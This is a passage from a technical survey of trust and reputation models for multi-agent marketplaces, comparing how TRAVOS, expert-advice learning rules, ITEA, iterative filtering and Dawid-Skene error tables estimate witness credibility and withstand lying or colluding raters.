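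The cutoff at each edge gets sharper as the agent gains experience. Suppose a witness's reports average 0.79, and 820 of the 1,000 dealings that followed were good. The witness was off by only 0.03, but its accuracy is about 0.06 because nearly all of the curve lies above 0.8. If another witness reported 0.61 and 750 of 1,000 dealings were good, its accuracy would be almost 1, even though it was off by 0.14.

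In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, Wang, Hang and Singh (2014) object that TRAVOS requires somebody to choose the number of bins by hand and that its accuracy measure suffers when the counts are large. They reverse the test that Teacy and colleagues published, describing it as the share of the report's curve that falls in the bin of the observed success rate. Under their description, a witness who is nearly right but very confident loses credibility. In the published version, the number of outcomes the truster has seen affects the accuracy, but the size of the report does not.

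Their own measure has no bins. If x is the success rate that the truster observed, a report scores

1 − √((E − x)² + σ²)

A report of 19 good and 6 bad dealings about a seller with an observed rate of 0.8 scores 0.90, which is suitably high for a nearly correct report. The measure gives less protection against exaggeration, because a higher count makes σ smaller and so raises the score. For a seller with four good dealings and one bad, a truthful report scores 0.82, and a report that multiplies both counts by ten scores 0.94. Wang and colleagues report that in their simulation the measure lowered the trust placed in a witness that began to exaggerate in this way, which is hard to reconcile with the published formula.

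TRAVOS also pools all the outcomes that followed reports in a bin, so it checks only whether the witness is right on average. Finer bins would not solve this problem. In a market where half of all dealings succeed, a witness that reports 0.5 for every seller gains an accuracy close to 1, although its reports do not help the truster choose between sellers. Because of this high accuracy, the truster accepts the witness's large counts almost in full.

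### Combining private and public credibility

A truster with little experience of a witness can also compare the witness's ratings with everyone else's. Zhang and Cohen, in *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Their model assumes a central server that stores each agent's ratings, and a rating is either 1, for a reputable seller, or 0.

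The server calculates a witness's *private credibility* from its ratings of sellers that the truster has also rated. It divides time into short windows so that a change in a seller's behaviour isn't mistaken for a lie by the witness. Within each window, it pairs the truster's latest rating of a seller with the witness's closest earlier one. If F of the N pairs agree, the private credibility is (F + 1)/(N + 2), the same formula as for a seller's success rate.

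The *public credibility* uses all of the witness's ratings. The server counts a rating as fair if it agrees with the majority of recent ratings of the same seller, then applies the same formula.

To decide how much weight the private score deserves, Zhang and Cohen use the *Chernoff bound*, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true one. With N independent pairs, the chance that the observed share of agreements is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). A truster that wants to be within ε with confidence γ therefore needs

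N_min = −(1/(2ε²)) × ln((1 − γ)/2)

For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.8, this is 50 × ln 10, or about 115 pairs. Raising the confidence to 0.95 increases the requirement to about 184. Halving the error to 0.05 at a confidence of 0.8 quadruples the requirement to about 460.

The weight w is N/N_min, up to a maximum of 1, and the witness's overall credibility is

w × private credibility + (1 − w) × public credibility

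The bound overestimates how many pairs the truster needs. A standard normal approximation gives about 41 pairs for the same error and confidence, even in the least favourable case. Under the model, the truster therefore keeps relying on public opinion after it has enough experience of its own.

The weight w that a truster gives to private credibility matters when most of the public ratings are false. In an example from Zhang and Cohen, a truster has 15 rating pairs with each of two witnesses. The witness that always agreed with the truster has a private credibility of 16/17, or 0.94, and the one that never agreed has 0.06. If the majority lies, the public scores are reversed, with 0.04 for the honest witness and 0.96 for the liar. With an error of 0.1, w is only 0.13, so the honest witness gets a combined credibility of 0.16 and the liar gets 0.84.

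A truster that accepts an error of 0.25 needs only 19 pairs. It then puts most of the weight on its private scores and gives the honest witness 0.75 and the liar 0.25. Zhang and Cohen take this as evidence that the model is robust. But a truster does not know whether the majority is lying, so it has no particular reason to choose the larger error. If it keeps the error at 0.1 and the public scores stay the same, it needs 57 pairs before it ranks the honest witness above the liar.

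They also simulated a market with 100 sellers and 80 witnesses, 60% of whom were dishonest. A witness's combined score still fell as its share of unfair ratings rose, but a score based on public ratings alone began to rise once more than 60% of the dishonest witnesses' ratings were unfair. However, the truster and every witness had each rated 80 of the 100 sellers, so the truster had about 64 sellers in common with each witness, which is more than most real buyers share with a stranger.

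### New witnesses

When a witness has no record, the curve for its past outcomes is uniform, and each of the five bins holds a fifth of the area. TRAVOS therefore gives every new witness an accuracy of 0.2. With ten bins the accuracy would be 0.1, so the number of bins also determines how much a truster believes new witnesses.

TRAVOS heavily discounts a report with an accuracy of 0.2. If all the witnesses in the 20-witness example are new, each report of eight dealings counts as less than one dealing. With six liars, TRAVOS gives an estimate of 0.59, against 0.70 for plain pooling. With 14 liars, it gives 0.41, against 0.30. This discounting makes the estimate better than plain pooling's when most strangers lie and worse when most tell the truth.

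Experience makes a large difference. Suppose the truster has had ten good dealings with sellers that always deliver, and before each one it received reports of the same kind from all 20 witnesses. Every honest witness now has an accuracy of 0.91 in the top bin, and every liar has an accuracy of practically zero in the bottom bin. The estimate for the next seller is 0.96 with six liars and 0.95 with 14, whereas the quantile filter gives 0.01 with 14 liars.

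An agent can test many witnesses with one dealing, so these ten dealings are enough for all 20 witnesses. The scores don't move equally fast. A stranger that praises a seller starts with an accuracy of 0.2, which rises to 0.36 after one good outcome or falls to 0.04 after one bad outcome.

Honest witnesses take longest to gain credibility when they report on middling sellers. If a witness truthfully reports 0.5 and half of the next ten dealings succeed, the agent's estimate of its accuracy is only 0.51, because ten outcomes are also consistent with many success rates outside the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. The estimate takes roughly 65 outcomes to reach 0.9.

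Witness reports can make an agent's estimates worse until its credibility scores distinguish liars from honest witnesses. In a simulation in which half of the witnesses lied, Teacy found that after ten past interactions with each witness, the truster did not yet fully discount the liars, and its estimates were temporarily worse than if it had used only its own experience. The effect disappeared with 20 interactions.

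A truster can learn credibility sooner by keeping one record for a group of witnesses instead of one for each member. Teacy describes *reputation brokers*, agents that pool the reports of everyone in an organisation. Every check of a broker's report adds to the same record, so it fills faster, but the truster can no longer tell which members are reliable. The truster must also avoid asking both a member and that member's broker, or it will count the member's dealings twice.

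In the personalized model, a witness that is new to the truster has a private credibility of 0.5 with a weight of zero, so its credibility depends entirely on its public score. That score is also 0.5 if the witness has never rated anyone. Otherwise, the witness may already have a long public record, which gives this model an advantage over TRAVOS as long as the majority is honest.

### What the truster needs in order to learn

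In many markets, an agent and a witness have little experience in common. Resnick and Zeckhauser studied 168,680 sales by 1,000 eBay sellers between February and June 1999. Of the buyer-seller pairs that traded, 89.0% did so only once in that period. A buyer in such a market would have to test a witness mainly on many different sellers, and only on those the witness had also rated.

Collecting the 115 pairs in Zhang and Cohen's example would take years on eBay. The median buyer in another of Resnick and Zeckhauser's samples bought 28 items in five months, and buyers left feedback on about half of the sales. At that rate, a buyer needs more than three years to submit 115 ratings, and each would have to be paired with a rating by the same witness. TRAVOS needs fewer pairs, since ten good outcomes after favourable reports give an accuracy of 0.91. But a buyer would rarely make even ten purchases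 from sellers that the same stranger has also rated.

Credibility is also hard to learn when nearly all ratings are the same. On eBay, 99.1% of the feedback from buyers was positive. If the few problems occur at random, an honest witness agrees with the truster about 98% of the time, and a witness that praises everybody agrees 99% of the time. Private credibility based on matching ratings would then be slightly higher for the indiscriminate witness.

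A witness's record is also useful only if the witness keeps the same identity. Resnick and Zeckhauser note that an eBay user could shed all earlier feedback by registering again with a new email address, although eBay was making this harder. In TRAVOS, the competitor with an accuracy of 0.0049 could return under another name and start again at 0.2. Its report of 61 dealings would then count as about one, which is still little but many times its previous weight. Witnesses would gain more from a new name in a model that gave strangers a higher starting score.

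The sellers and witnesses must also behave much as they did before. Teacy and colleagues assume that behaviour does not change, but call this assumption unsafe in many cases. Suppose a witness has 50 good outcomes in the top bin and then starts to praise sellers that always fail. Its accuracy falls to 0.5 only after 12 failures. If the truster multiplied the old counts by 0.9 after every outcome, two failures would be enough. But the accuracy could then never rise above 0.91, because the truster would in effect remember only about ten outcomes.

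Wang and colleagues included such forgetting in their model and tested it with two witnesses, one of which turned bad halfway through. The seller's true success rate was 0.90. The truster's estimate of it dropped to about 0.71 when the witness changed and returned to about 0.88 within five rounds. Trust in the bad witness fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten rounds.

How fast a truster should forget old experience depends on how often behaviour changes, which the truster usually doesn't know. When Wang and colleagues estimate how a seller will behave, they treat the truster's own history with the seller as a witness, and give it less weight if it predicts the latest outcomes badly. On feedback for five Amazon sellers, the average error was 0.34, against 0.35 for the best fixed rate of forgetting, which could only be identified in hindsight.

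Zhang and Cohen (2006), in *Trusting Advice from Other Buyers in E-Marketplaces*, likewise criticise TRAVOS for assuming that sellers act consistently, and for going through all of a witness's past advice each time it scores a new report. The truster can avoid this repeated work by keeping running totals of good and bad outcomes for each bin, which is ten numbers per witness. To give old outcomes less weight, it can multiply these totals by a factor below one. Simple learning rules store only a single weight per witness and adjust it after each outcome.

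Finally, the truster must see how each dealing turned out, and it sees this only for sellers it chooses. A truster that believes false praise has a bad dealing but learns something about the witness, whereas one that believes false criticism of a good seller goes elsewhere and leaves the lie untested. TRAVOS limits this problem by giving strangers little influence at the start, so one alone can seldom put the truster off a seller. Several strangers telling the same lie may still succeed, and their accuracy would then stay at 0.2 however often they repeated it. The truster would have to deal with criticised sellers occasionally to find out whether the criticism was true.

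## Can a simple learning rule replace a detailed model of each witness?

TRAVOS describes each witness by several beta curves, one for each bin. A truster could instead keep a single number per witness, a weight, and lower it whenever the witness's reports turn out wrong. Computer scientists study rules of this kind as *prediction with expert advice*, where the "experts" are the witnesses. In each round:

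1. Every witness predicts the outcome of the next dealing with a number between 0 and 1.
2. The truster predicts with the weighted average of these numbers. All weights start equal.
3. The truster sees the outcome, 1 for a good dealing and 0 for a bad one.
4. It lowers each witness's weight according to how wrong that witness was.

The oldest version, Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, handles yes-or-no predictions and multiplies a witness's weight by a fixed factor, such as one half, after each mistake. Suppose 20 witnesses start with a weight of 1 each, and 14 of them always predict that a reliable seller will fail. The liars' total weight drops from 14 to 7 after one dealing and to 3.5 after two, when the six honest witnesses outvote them. If 19 of the 20 lied, the one honest witness would outvote them after five dealings.

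For predictions between 0 and 1, the usual rule multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the witness's *loss*, for example the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, and η is the *learning rate*. In the earlier example of 20 witnesses, honest ones report 0.9 and liars 0.1, so their squared losses after a good dealing are 0.01 and 0.81. If 14 lie and η is 0.49, the truster's estimate starts at 0.34, passes 0.5 after three good dealings and reaches 0.86 after ten.

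### How much worse than the best witness?

The truster's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single witness, chosen in hindsight. A short argument limits it. If all N weights start at 1, the total weight starts at N, and it can never fall below the best witness's own weight, e^(−ηL), where L is that witness's total loss. But whenever the truster loses ℓ in a round, the total weight shrinks at least by the factor e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), provided losses lie between 0 and 1 and the loss function is convex. Combining the two facts over T rounds gives

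regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of learning too slowly, and the second is the cost of overreacting to single outcomes. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

which is the form in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022). For 20 witnesses the excess loss is at most about 0.12 a round after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 1,000. In the worst case no algorithm can improve on growth in proportion to √(T ln N), according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), and a learning rate that shrinks over time gives the same growth without knowing T in advance.

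Squared loss allows a better guarantee than the general one. With η fixed at 1/2, the regret never exceeds 2 ln N, because e^(−x²/2) is concave for errors x between −1 and 1. For 20 witnesses, the total regret is at most about six, however long the dealings go on.

These bounds hold even if most witnesses lie, because they compare the truster with its best witness and assume nothing about the others. The number of witnesses, N, affects the bounds only through ln N. With 1,000 witnesses instead of 20, the general bound after 100 rounds rises from 0.12 to 0.19 a round, even if 999 of them lie. The argument also doesn't require sellers or witnesses to behave with fixed probabilities. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi contrast this approach with stochastic modelling for that reason in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Without a probabilistic model, they measure a forecaster by its accumulated loss.

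The bounds are weak for the first few dealings. After ten rounds with 20 witnesses, the general bound allows an excess loss of 0.39 a round, while a truster that ignored every witness and always predicted 0.5 would have a squared loss of only 0.25. Even if one witness is perfect, neither bound guarantees a loss below 0.25 until after about 24 rounds. The bounds also mean little if the best witness is bad, because they only compare the truster with that witness. If all 20 witnesses report 0.1 for a seller that always delivers, every weighted average is 0.1. A truster can protect itself by adding an imaginary witness that always predicts 0.5, or one that reports the truster's own experience.

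### Yu and Singh's version

*Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2003) applies the weighted majority idea to witnesses. Each testimony consists of three shares that add up to 1: belief that the trustee is trustworthy, belief that it is not, and "don't know". The truster multiplies the first two shares by the witness's weight and adds the amount they lose to "don't know". For example, a testimony of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 from a witness with a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The truster then combines the testimonies with Dempster's rule, the standard way of merging such shares.

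After dealing with the trustee, the truster converts each testimony into a probability p, compares it with its own rating ρ, and multiplies the witness's weight by

1 − (1 − β)|p − ρ|

With β at 0.5, a completely wrong testimony halves the weight, and an error of 0.2 reduces it by 10%. Since the factor never exceeds 1, weights never rise. This is harmless in a weighted average, where only the ratios between weights matter, but here a lower weight turns belief into "don't know". Even an honest witness that is often slightly off therefore gradually loses its influence.

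Yu and Singh simulated three kinds of deception. If x is the true rating, a *complementary* witness reports 1 − x. A witness that *exaggerates positively* reports α + x − αx, and one that *exaggerates negatively* reports x − αx/(1 − α). They set α to 0.1 in the main experiment, so a true rating of 0.9 became 0.1, 0.91 or 0.80 respectively. Positive exaggeration barely changes the ratings of good trustees, and the weight update barely lowers the weight of a witness that does it.

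Of 100 agents, 70 were honest, ten gave complementary ratings, ten exaggerated upwards and ten exaggerated downwards. Agents found witnesses by asking neighbours, who could refer them onwards through chains of up to six agents. These searches found 10% of the agents that had dealt with the trustee at first, and half after 15,000 cycles. The average rating error fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 cycles and below 0.05 after 8,000. The average weight of complementary witnesses dropped from 1 to about 0.2 in the first 5,000 cycles, while the weights of honest witnesses hardly changed.

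Only one agent made a query in each cycle, so 5,000 cycles amount to only about 50 queries per agent. Increasing the number of witnesses from one to six helped surprisingly little, reducing the error at that point only from 20% to 17%. The main attraction of expert advice is that it can work when most witnesses lie, but the experiment did not test this, because 70% of agents were honest and another 20% were only mildly deceptive.

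The way a rule measures error also affects which reports it rewards. Suppose a truster scores each report p by its absolute difference from a single outcome, |p − ρ|, where ρ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a seller succeeds nine times in ten, a witness that truthfully reports 0.9 has an average loss of 0.18, while one that exaggerates and reports 1 has an average loss of only 0.10. Squared loss favors the truthful witness, whose average loss is then 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the one that exaggerates.

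Even with squared loss, a witness that cares about its future weight may misreport its beliefs. Under the exponential rule with η = 0.49, the witness in this example maximises its expected weight after the next dealing by reporting about 0.93 instead of its true estimate of 0.9. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) discusses this problem, which Roughgarden and Schrijvers posed in 2017 for experts who report to maximise their own reputation.

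### ITEA

In *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (2019), Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles proposed ITEA, an especially simple form of expert advice. The truster collects a report on every trustee from every witness, computes a weighted average of the reports on each trustee, and deals with the trustee that has the highest average. It then multiplies each witness's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η is the learning rate and ℓ is the witness's squared loss. ITEA needs no curves, bins or record of past reports.

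Witnesses report a success rate instead of counts, so a liar gains nothing by inventing thousands of dealings. But the truster also can't tell a witness with two dealings from one with 200. If all 20 witnesses in the running example are honest, ITEA gives 0.9, the average of their reports, while pooling their 160 dealings gives 0.99.

ITEA also keeps a separate weight for each pair of witness and trustee, so, like the quantile filter, it can handle a witness that lies only about a competitor. However, nothing the truster learns about a witness from one seller carries over to the next. In the example with 14 liars, TRAVOS could use ten dealings with other sellers to reach an estimate of 0.95 for a new one, while ITEA would start again at 0.34. After ten good dealings with the new seller, ITEA would reach 0.86, but by then the truster's own record alone would give 0.92.

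Parhizkar and colleagues compared ITEA with four other models. Besides TRAVOS, they chose:

- **ACT** (2014), by Han Yu and colleagues, which uses *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. It strengthens choices that led to good results, and in this way adjusts which witnesses the truster uses and how much weight their advice gets against the truster's own experience.
- **MET** (2013), by Jiang, Zhang and Ong, which gives each truster a network of witnesses with credibility scores. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters these networks and selects those that score best on a measure of fitness.
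- **HABIT** (2012), a Bayesian model that looks for correlations between witnesses' reports and the truster's experience, and within groups of trustees.

Each simulation had one truster, ten sellers and 100 witnesses. The sellers' success rates were random values from 0.1 to 0.9, and each witness had already dealt with each seller about 300 times, so honest reports were nearly exact. The truster then chose sellers using only the witnesses' advice until it had 50 good dealings. The table shows the share of its dealings that failed when 90% of the witnesses were dishonest, averaged over 100 sets of sellers.

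| What dishonest witnesses report | ITEA | TRAVOS | MET | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values for about half the sellers | 15% | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Random values for all sellers | 17% | 17% | 29% | 25% |
| The worst seller's record for about half the sellers | 14% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| The best seller's record for about half the sellers | 13% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| True values minus at least 0.8 | 15% | 15% | 14% | 20% |
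| True values plus at least 0.8 | 15% | 16% | 14% | 31% |
| A million failures for every seller | 15% | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| A million successes for every seller | 16% | 15% | 13% | 43% |
| Constant failure for good sellers, the truth for bad ones | 62% | 59% | 60% | 53% |
| Constant success for bad sellers, the truth for good ones | 23% | 21% | 59% | 60% |

HABIT did significantly worse than the other models everywhere except in the second-to-last attack, where it beat them all by a wide margin. Parhizkar and colleagues concluded that ITEA, TRAVOS and MET were about equally good on average. They also found that one model clearly beat another on particular sets of sellers, and argued that this undermines earlier claims based on a single set, including the claim that MET outperforms TRAVOS.

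The results of 13% to 16% leave almost no room for improvement. The best of ten such sellers has an average success rate of 0.86, so a truster that always chose it would still see about 14% of its dealings fail. But most of these attacks are easier to withstand than one would expect from the figure of 90%. If 90 witnesses claim that every seller always fails, the plain average for each seller is a tenth of its true rate. The best seller still has the highest average, so the truster can choose well without learning anything about the witnesses. Much the same applies to the other attacks except the last two and, to a lesser extent, the fully random reports. Parhizkar and colleagues did not compare ITEA with an equal-weight average, so it is hard to tell how much its learning contributed.

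The second measure, the average error of the estimates for all ten sellers, supports this reading. When dishonest witnesses reported a million failures for every seller, a plain average would be off by 0.45. ITEA's error after 50 dealings was 0.38, because it had corrected the weights mostly for the sellers it dealt with. TRAVOS, which carries credibility over between sellers, had an error of 0.22. The gap was larger when they reported a million successes for every seller, with errors of 0.44 for ITEA and 0.11 for TRAVOS. ITEA was more accurate when they reported random values for half the sellers, with an error of 0.09 against 0.15 for TRAVOS.

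The two selective attacks show a limit of the regret bound, which covers only the dealings that take place and not those that false criticism prevents. When liars claim that good sellers always fail, a seller with a true success rate of 0.9 gets a weighted average of only 0.09. A seller with a true rate of 0.4 gets 0.4, because everyone tells the truth about it, so the truster deals with that seller. The truster's prediction is as accurate as any witness's, so its regret is about zero, but the seller fails 60% of the time, which is worse than the truster would do by choosing sellers at random.

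The truster can test false praise for bad sellers, and ITEA and TRAVOS both recovered fairly well from that attack. But ITEA's failure rate rose from 23% to 55% when dishonest witnesses could return under new names, because ITEA gives each newcomer the average weight. Parhizkar and colleagues class this as a slight worsening, which seems too mild.

### Time and memory

For 50 dealings with ten sellers and 100 witnesses, Parhizkar and colleagues measured these running times on a laptop:

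| Model | Seconds | How the work grows with M sellers and K witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| ITEA | 0.23 | M × K |
| ACT | 0.80 | M × K |
| TRAVOS | 11.4 | M × K |
| HABIT | 27.4 | M² × K |
| MET | 54.3 | M × K² |

MET's time per dealing was therefore about one second, which many applications could tolerate. With 1,000 witnesses, it would take at least a minute and a half if the time grows with the square of the number of witnesses. TRAVOS was 50 times slower than ITEA, but its computation grows at the same rate as ITEA's.

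Parhizkar and colleagues also reject TRAVOS for large systems because it stores every past report from every witness. That objection applies more to their implementation than to the method, because TRAVOS can work from ten running totals per witness, or 1,000 for 100 witnesses. ITEA needs one weight for each pair of witness and seller, which is also 1,000 if there are ten sellers. With 10,000 sellers, ITEA would need up to a million weights, while TRAVOS would still need only 1,000 totals, plus any records of the agent's own dealings. ITEA's real advantages are that it runs fast and takes few lines of code.

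### When the truster's own experience becomes redundant

In the 2019 simulations, the truster chose sellers by advice alone. Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Direct Trust and Indirect Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied when the truster should also use its own dealings with a seller. They kept the ten earlier attacks and added four in which witnesses switch between honest reports and reports with the good and bad counts swapped. They cut the number of witnesses to ten so that the truster's own experience would be more likely to matter, and ran each simulation until 500 dealings had succeeded.

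A truster that ignored witnesses failed in 23% of its dealings. The best way of combining the two estimates was to weight the witnesses' by e^(−0.1n) and the truster's own by 1 − e^(−0.1n), where n is the number of dealings the truster has had with that seller. The witnesses' estimate then gets all the weight at first, about half after seven dealings and 5% after 30. The table shows ITEA's failure rates with 80% of witnesses dishonest.

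| Dishonest witnesses | Advice alone | Fading advice | Equal average of advice and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values for about half the sellers | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Random values for all sellers | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Constant failure for good sellers | 55% | 51% | 30% |
| Honest for 100 dealings, then dishonest | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| Switching every ten dealings | 36% | 15% | 15% |
| Switching at random | 16% | 15% | 16% |

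When witnesses lied in a consistent way, the truster's own experience usually added little and sometimes did harm. By the time the truster had enough dealings to rely on its own record, ITEA's estimates were about as good as that record. Its own experience became essential when witnesses changed their behaviour after a long consistent period. ITEA's creators had expected in 2019 that it would cope well with such changes, because its guarantee does not assume stable behaviour. But once the liars reverse their reports, a good seller looks bad and the truster stops dealing with it, so the guarantee again does not cover the lie that matters. The learning rate was also low, since the formula gives 0.19 for ten witnesses and 500 rounds, well below the 0.5 that squared loss permits.

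Fading advice hardly helps against false criticism of good sellers, because the witnesses' estimate keeps its full weight when the truster has never tried a seller (n = 0). Averaging the truster's and witnesses' estimates equally works better, partly by accident, because the truster's own estimate for an untried seller is 0.5. This raises a falsely criticised seller's score enough for the truster to try it.

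Across all 14 attacks, ITEA with fading advice had 38 statistically significant wins and five losses against the other three models, which also used fading advice. ACT came close, with 30 wins and three losses, although it had done poorly on advice alone. TRAVOS had nine wins and 35 losses, and MET had seven wins and 41 losses. Much of the difference between the learning rules therefore disappears once the truster stops relying on witnesses at the right time, at least in simulations where it can deal with the same ten sellers hundreds of times.

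A more recent model tries to build forgetting into the weights themselves. In DOL3, which Ramamoorthy, Gupta and Sundaram (2024), in *Distributed Online Life-Long Learning (DOL3) for Multi-agent Trust and Reputation Assessment*, designed for sellers whose quality changes quickly, observers share their scores for sellers with their neighbours. An observer updates a neighbour's weight w for a particular seller to

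w^γ × e^(−η|d|)

where d is the difference between their scores and γ, which is at most 1, acts as a forgetting factor. DOL3 also resets what it has learned at regular intervals, which makes the observer try sellers it had written off. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that it did better than MET, ACT and three other models in 90% of cases, but they did not compare it with ITEA. For a seller that only the neighbour has observed, the observer has no score of its own to compare, and DOL3 falls back on a preset "blind-trust" value.

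## Can credibility be learned when nobody can check the ratings?

TRAVOS and the learning rules score a witness by comparing its reports with the truster's own later dealings. On many rating sites this comparison is impossible because nobody ever observes the true quality of a film or an explanatory note. The site has only a table of who gave what rating to which item. Several methods use this table alone to estimate the quality of every item and the reliability of every rater (the witness here) at the same time. They keep a score for each rater, as credibility weighting does, but base it on agreement with other raters, as the quantile filter does. Zhang and Cohen's public credibility score compares each witness with the majority, and the methods below repeat the comparison with updated estimates each time.

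### Iterative filtering

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Decoding information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally distorted sources*, start from a standard result in statistics. If raters make independent errors of different sizes, the most accurate weighted average gives each rater a weight of one divided by the variance of its errors. Nobody knows the variances, so *iterative filtering* estimates them from the ratings:

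1. Average the ratings of each item, with equal weights for all raters.
2. For each rater, compute the mean squared distance between its ratings and these averages.
3. Set each rater's weight to the inverse of that distance.
4. Average the ratings again with the new weights, and return to step 2 until the averages stop changing.

The method assigns weights and removes no raters, despite its name. Suppose raters A and B both give two items 0.8 and 0.4, while C gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The first averages are 0.60 and 0.57. The mean squared distance from these averages is 0.034 for A and B and 0.136 for C, four times as large. The weights are therefore 4:4:1, and the new averages are 0.73 and 0.46. The next round gives weights of 64:64:1 and averages of 0.80 and 0.40, and the one after that gives weights of 16,384:16,384:1. C's ratings are still included but no longer have a noticeable effect.

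If A and B are lying and C is right, reweighting moves the estimate towards the false ratings. The plain average for the first item is 0.40 too high, and the error grows to 0.53 after one round of reweighting and almost 0.60 after two. Like the quantile filter, the method works only if the larger group of witnesses is honest. Yu, Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that if all the ratings are biased in the same direction, nothing can recover the truth from the ratings alone.

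The answer can also depend on the starting weights. If C started with five times the weight of A or B, the weights would shift towards C in every round and the method would settle on C's ratings. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (de Kerchove and Van Dooren, 2007) points out that weighting by inverse distance can produce several solutions. It uses the weight c − d instead, where d is the rater's mean squared distance and c is a constant large enough that no weight is negative, and proves that this version always converges to a single solution.

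The constant c controls how much the method discounts raters who disagree with the others. With c at 0.61, the three-rater example ends at 0.63 and 0.54, close to the plain averages. As c falls towards 0.305, the result approaches 0.80 and 0.40.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren tested their version on 100,000 film ratings from 943 users. They added 237 fake users, a fifth of the new total, and measured how far the films' scores moved. When the fake users rated at random, the scores moved by a total of 182, compared with 259 for plain averages. When the fake users gave the lowest rating to every film except one favourite, the scores moved by 267, compared with 638. These fake users were easy to spot, and de Kerchove and Van Dooren call their behaviour "somewhat naive".

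Yu, Zhang and colleagues simulated a less obvious kind of dishonesty, in which members of a community overrated their friends and underrated their enemies by twice the typical size of their honest errors. The estimates stayed close to the truth even when most members were friends or enemies of the rater. But each member had as many enemies as friends, chosen at random, so many of the distortions cancelled out, which would not happen if colluders agreed on a target.

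### Collusion aimed at the first average

Rezvani, Allahbakhsh and colleagues (2015) warn in *An Iterative Algorithm for Reputation Aggregation in Multi-dimensional and Multinomial Rating Systems* that iterative methods cope reasonably well with simple collusion but remain vulnerable to attackers who know how the methods work. One weakness is that the first round rewards closeness to the plain average, which attackers can influence.

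Suppose ten raters judge several sellers that all deserve 0.9. Seven honest raters report 0.9 and three liars report 0.1. The plain average is 0.66, which is closer to the honest ratings, so the method soon arrives at 0.9. Suppose instead that one of the liars predicts the plain average and reports 0.72 to match it. Its distance from the average is almost zero, so its weight is thousands of times that of an honest rater, and the estimate stays at 0.72. Three raters out of ten can therefore defeat the method, but they need a good idea of what the others will report.

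The weight c − d limits the damage because no rater's weight can exceed c. With the smallest workable c, the estimate in this example is about 0.88.

Another defence is to stop measuring distance from an average. *Rating through Voting* (2012) treats the possible ratings of an item, such as one to five stars, as candidates in an election. A rating's credibility depends on how much the raters who chose it are trusted, and a rater's trust is the sum of the credibility of the ratings they chose. The method updates credibility and trust in turn until they stop changing, and only then calculates the item's score. The liar that reported the average would gain nothing, since nobody else chose that rating.

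Rezvani and colleagues, some of whom had devised the voting method, later objected that it ignores how far apart the ratings are. If a product deserves five stars, a rating of three is closer than a rating of one. Their revised version passes part of each rating's credibility to neighbouring ratings. This is fairer to honest raters who are slightly off, but it also returns some influence to a liar who reports a value between those of the honest raters and the other liars. In both versions, a large enough group of liars who choose the same rating can still win.

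### Dawid and Skene's error tables

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for ratings that are categories, such as "good" and "bad". It gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single weight. One row of the table shows how often the rater calls a good item good or bad, and the other does the same for bad items. The method uses *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between estimating the hidden truth and estimating the error rates:

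1. Make a first guess at the probability that each item is good, for example the share of raters who called it good.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate each rater's error table, along with the overall share of good items.
3. Treat the tables as correct and recalculate each item's probability. For each category, multiply its overall share by the probability that each rater would give its actual label to an item of that category. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
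4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives error rates for 18 people who judged whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesise. They chose the right label 90.5% of the time for the more common category, which covered 61.3% of compounds, and 71.7% of the time for the other. A vote for the common category therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.905/0.283, or 3.2, while a vote for the rarer category multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.717/0.095, or 7.5. If two people disagree about a compound, it has a 60% chance of belonging to the rarer category. A single weight per rater could not produce this result, because it would give both votes the same strength.

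The method has a definite answer only under certain conditions, and one condition is that enough raters judge the same items. With two categories, the unknowns are the share of good items and two error rates for each rater. With two raters, there are five unknowns, but the frequencies of the four possible voting patterns provide only three independent numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so three is the minimum. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two classifiers, both language models, and anchored it with 400 human labels.

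Raters must also be better than chance on balance, because the model would predict the same votes if "good" and "bad" were swapped for every item and every rater's error table were reversed to match. With 14 liars among 20 raters, a calculation that starts from the majority vote will normally converge on the reversed labels.

Colluders break the third condition, that raters' errors are independent. Suppose seven raters judge a large number of items, half of them good. Four are honest, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The other three toss one coin for each item and all report the result. A majority vote is right about 62% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method, started from that vote, assigns the three colluders almost perfect accuracy because they always agree. It then treats the coin toss as the truth, so it is right only half the time, even though the colluders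 are a minority.

When the conditions hold, the error tables are clearly better than simpler rules. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared them with two such rules in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, some from adversarial annotators. Over 60 runs, the error tables recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote, and 3.9 to 7.0 points more often than a vote with one reliability weight per annotator. Without adversaries, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. It was 8.7 to 10.8 points over majority vote when annotators missed positives more often than they reported false ones, an asymmetry that a table can capture. But the simulation drew each vote independently, so it did not test collusion.

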